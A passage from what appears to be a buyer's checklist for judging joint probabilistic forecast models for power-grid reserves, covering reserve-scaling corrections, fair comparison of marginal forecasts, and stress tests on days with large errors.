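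4. *Would a simple adjustment do as well?* In the day-ahead test by Yao and colleagues, independent scenarios led to shortfalls 3.3% of the time instead of 10%. An operator who noticed this could reduce every reserve by the same percentage until the past shortfall rate reached 10%. The study doesn't test this correction, which might capture much of the saving if the operator needs only one reserve figure. It wouldn't help an operator who also has to decide where to place the reserve.

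5. *Does the evidence for the model keep the marginal forecasts fixed?* A vendor may compare a new joint model with an old set of separate forecasts and credit the whole improvement to correlation. The buyer should ask for the cost with the new model's own scenarios shuffled site by site.

6. *What happens when errors are unusually large?* A model can save a little on ordinary days and lose more on a few bad ones. The buyer should look at costs on the worst days separately and compare the model with reused past PIT values, which don't depend on a normal copula. If the record contains too few bad days, multiplying past errors by two or four gives a rough stress test.
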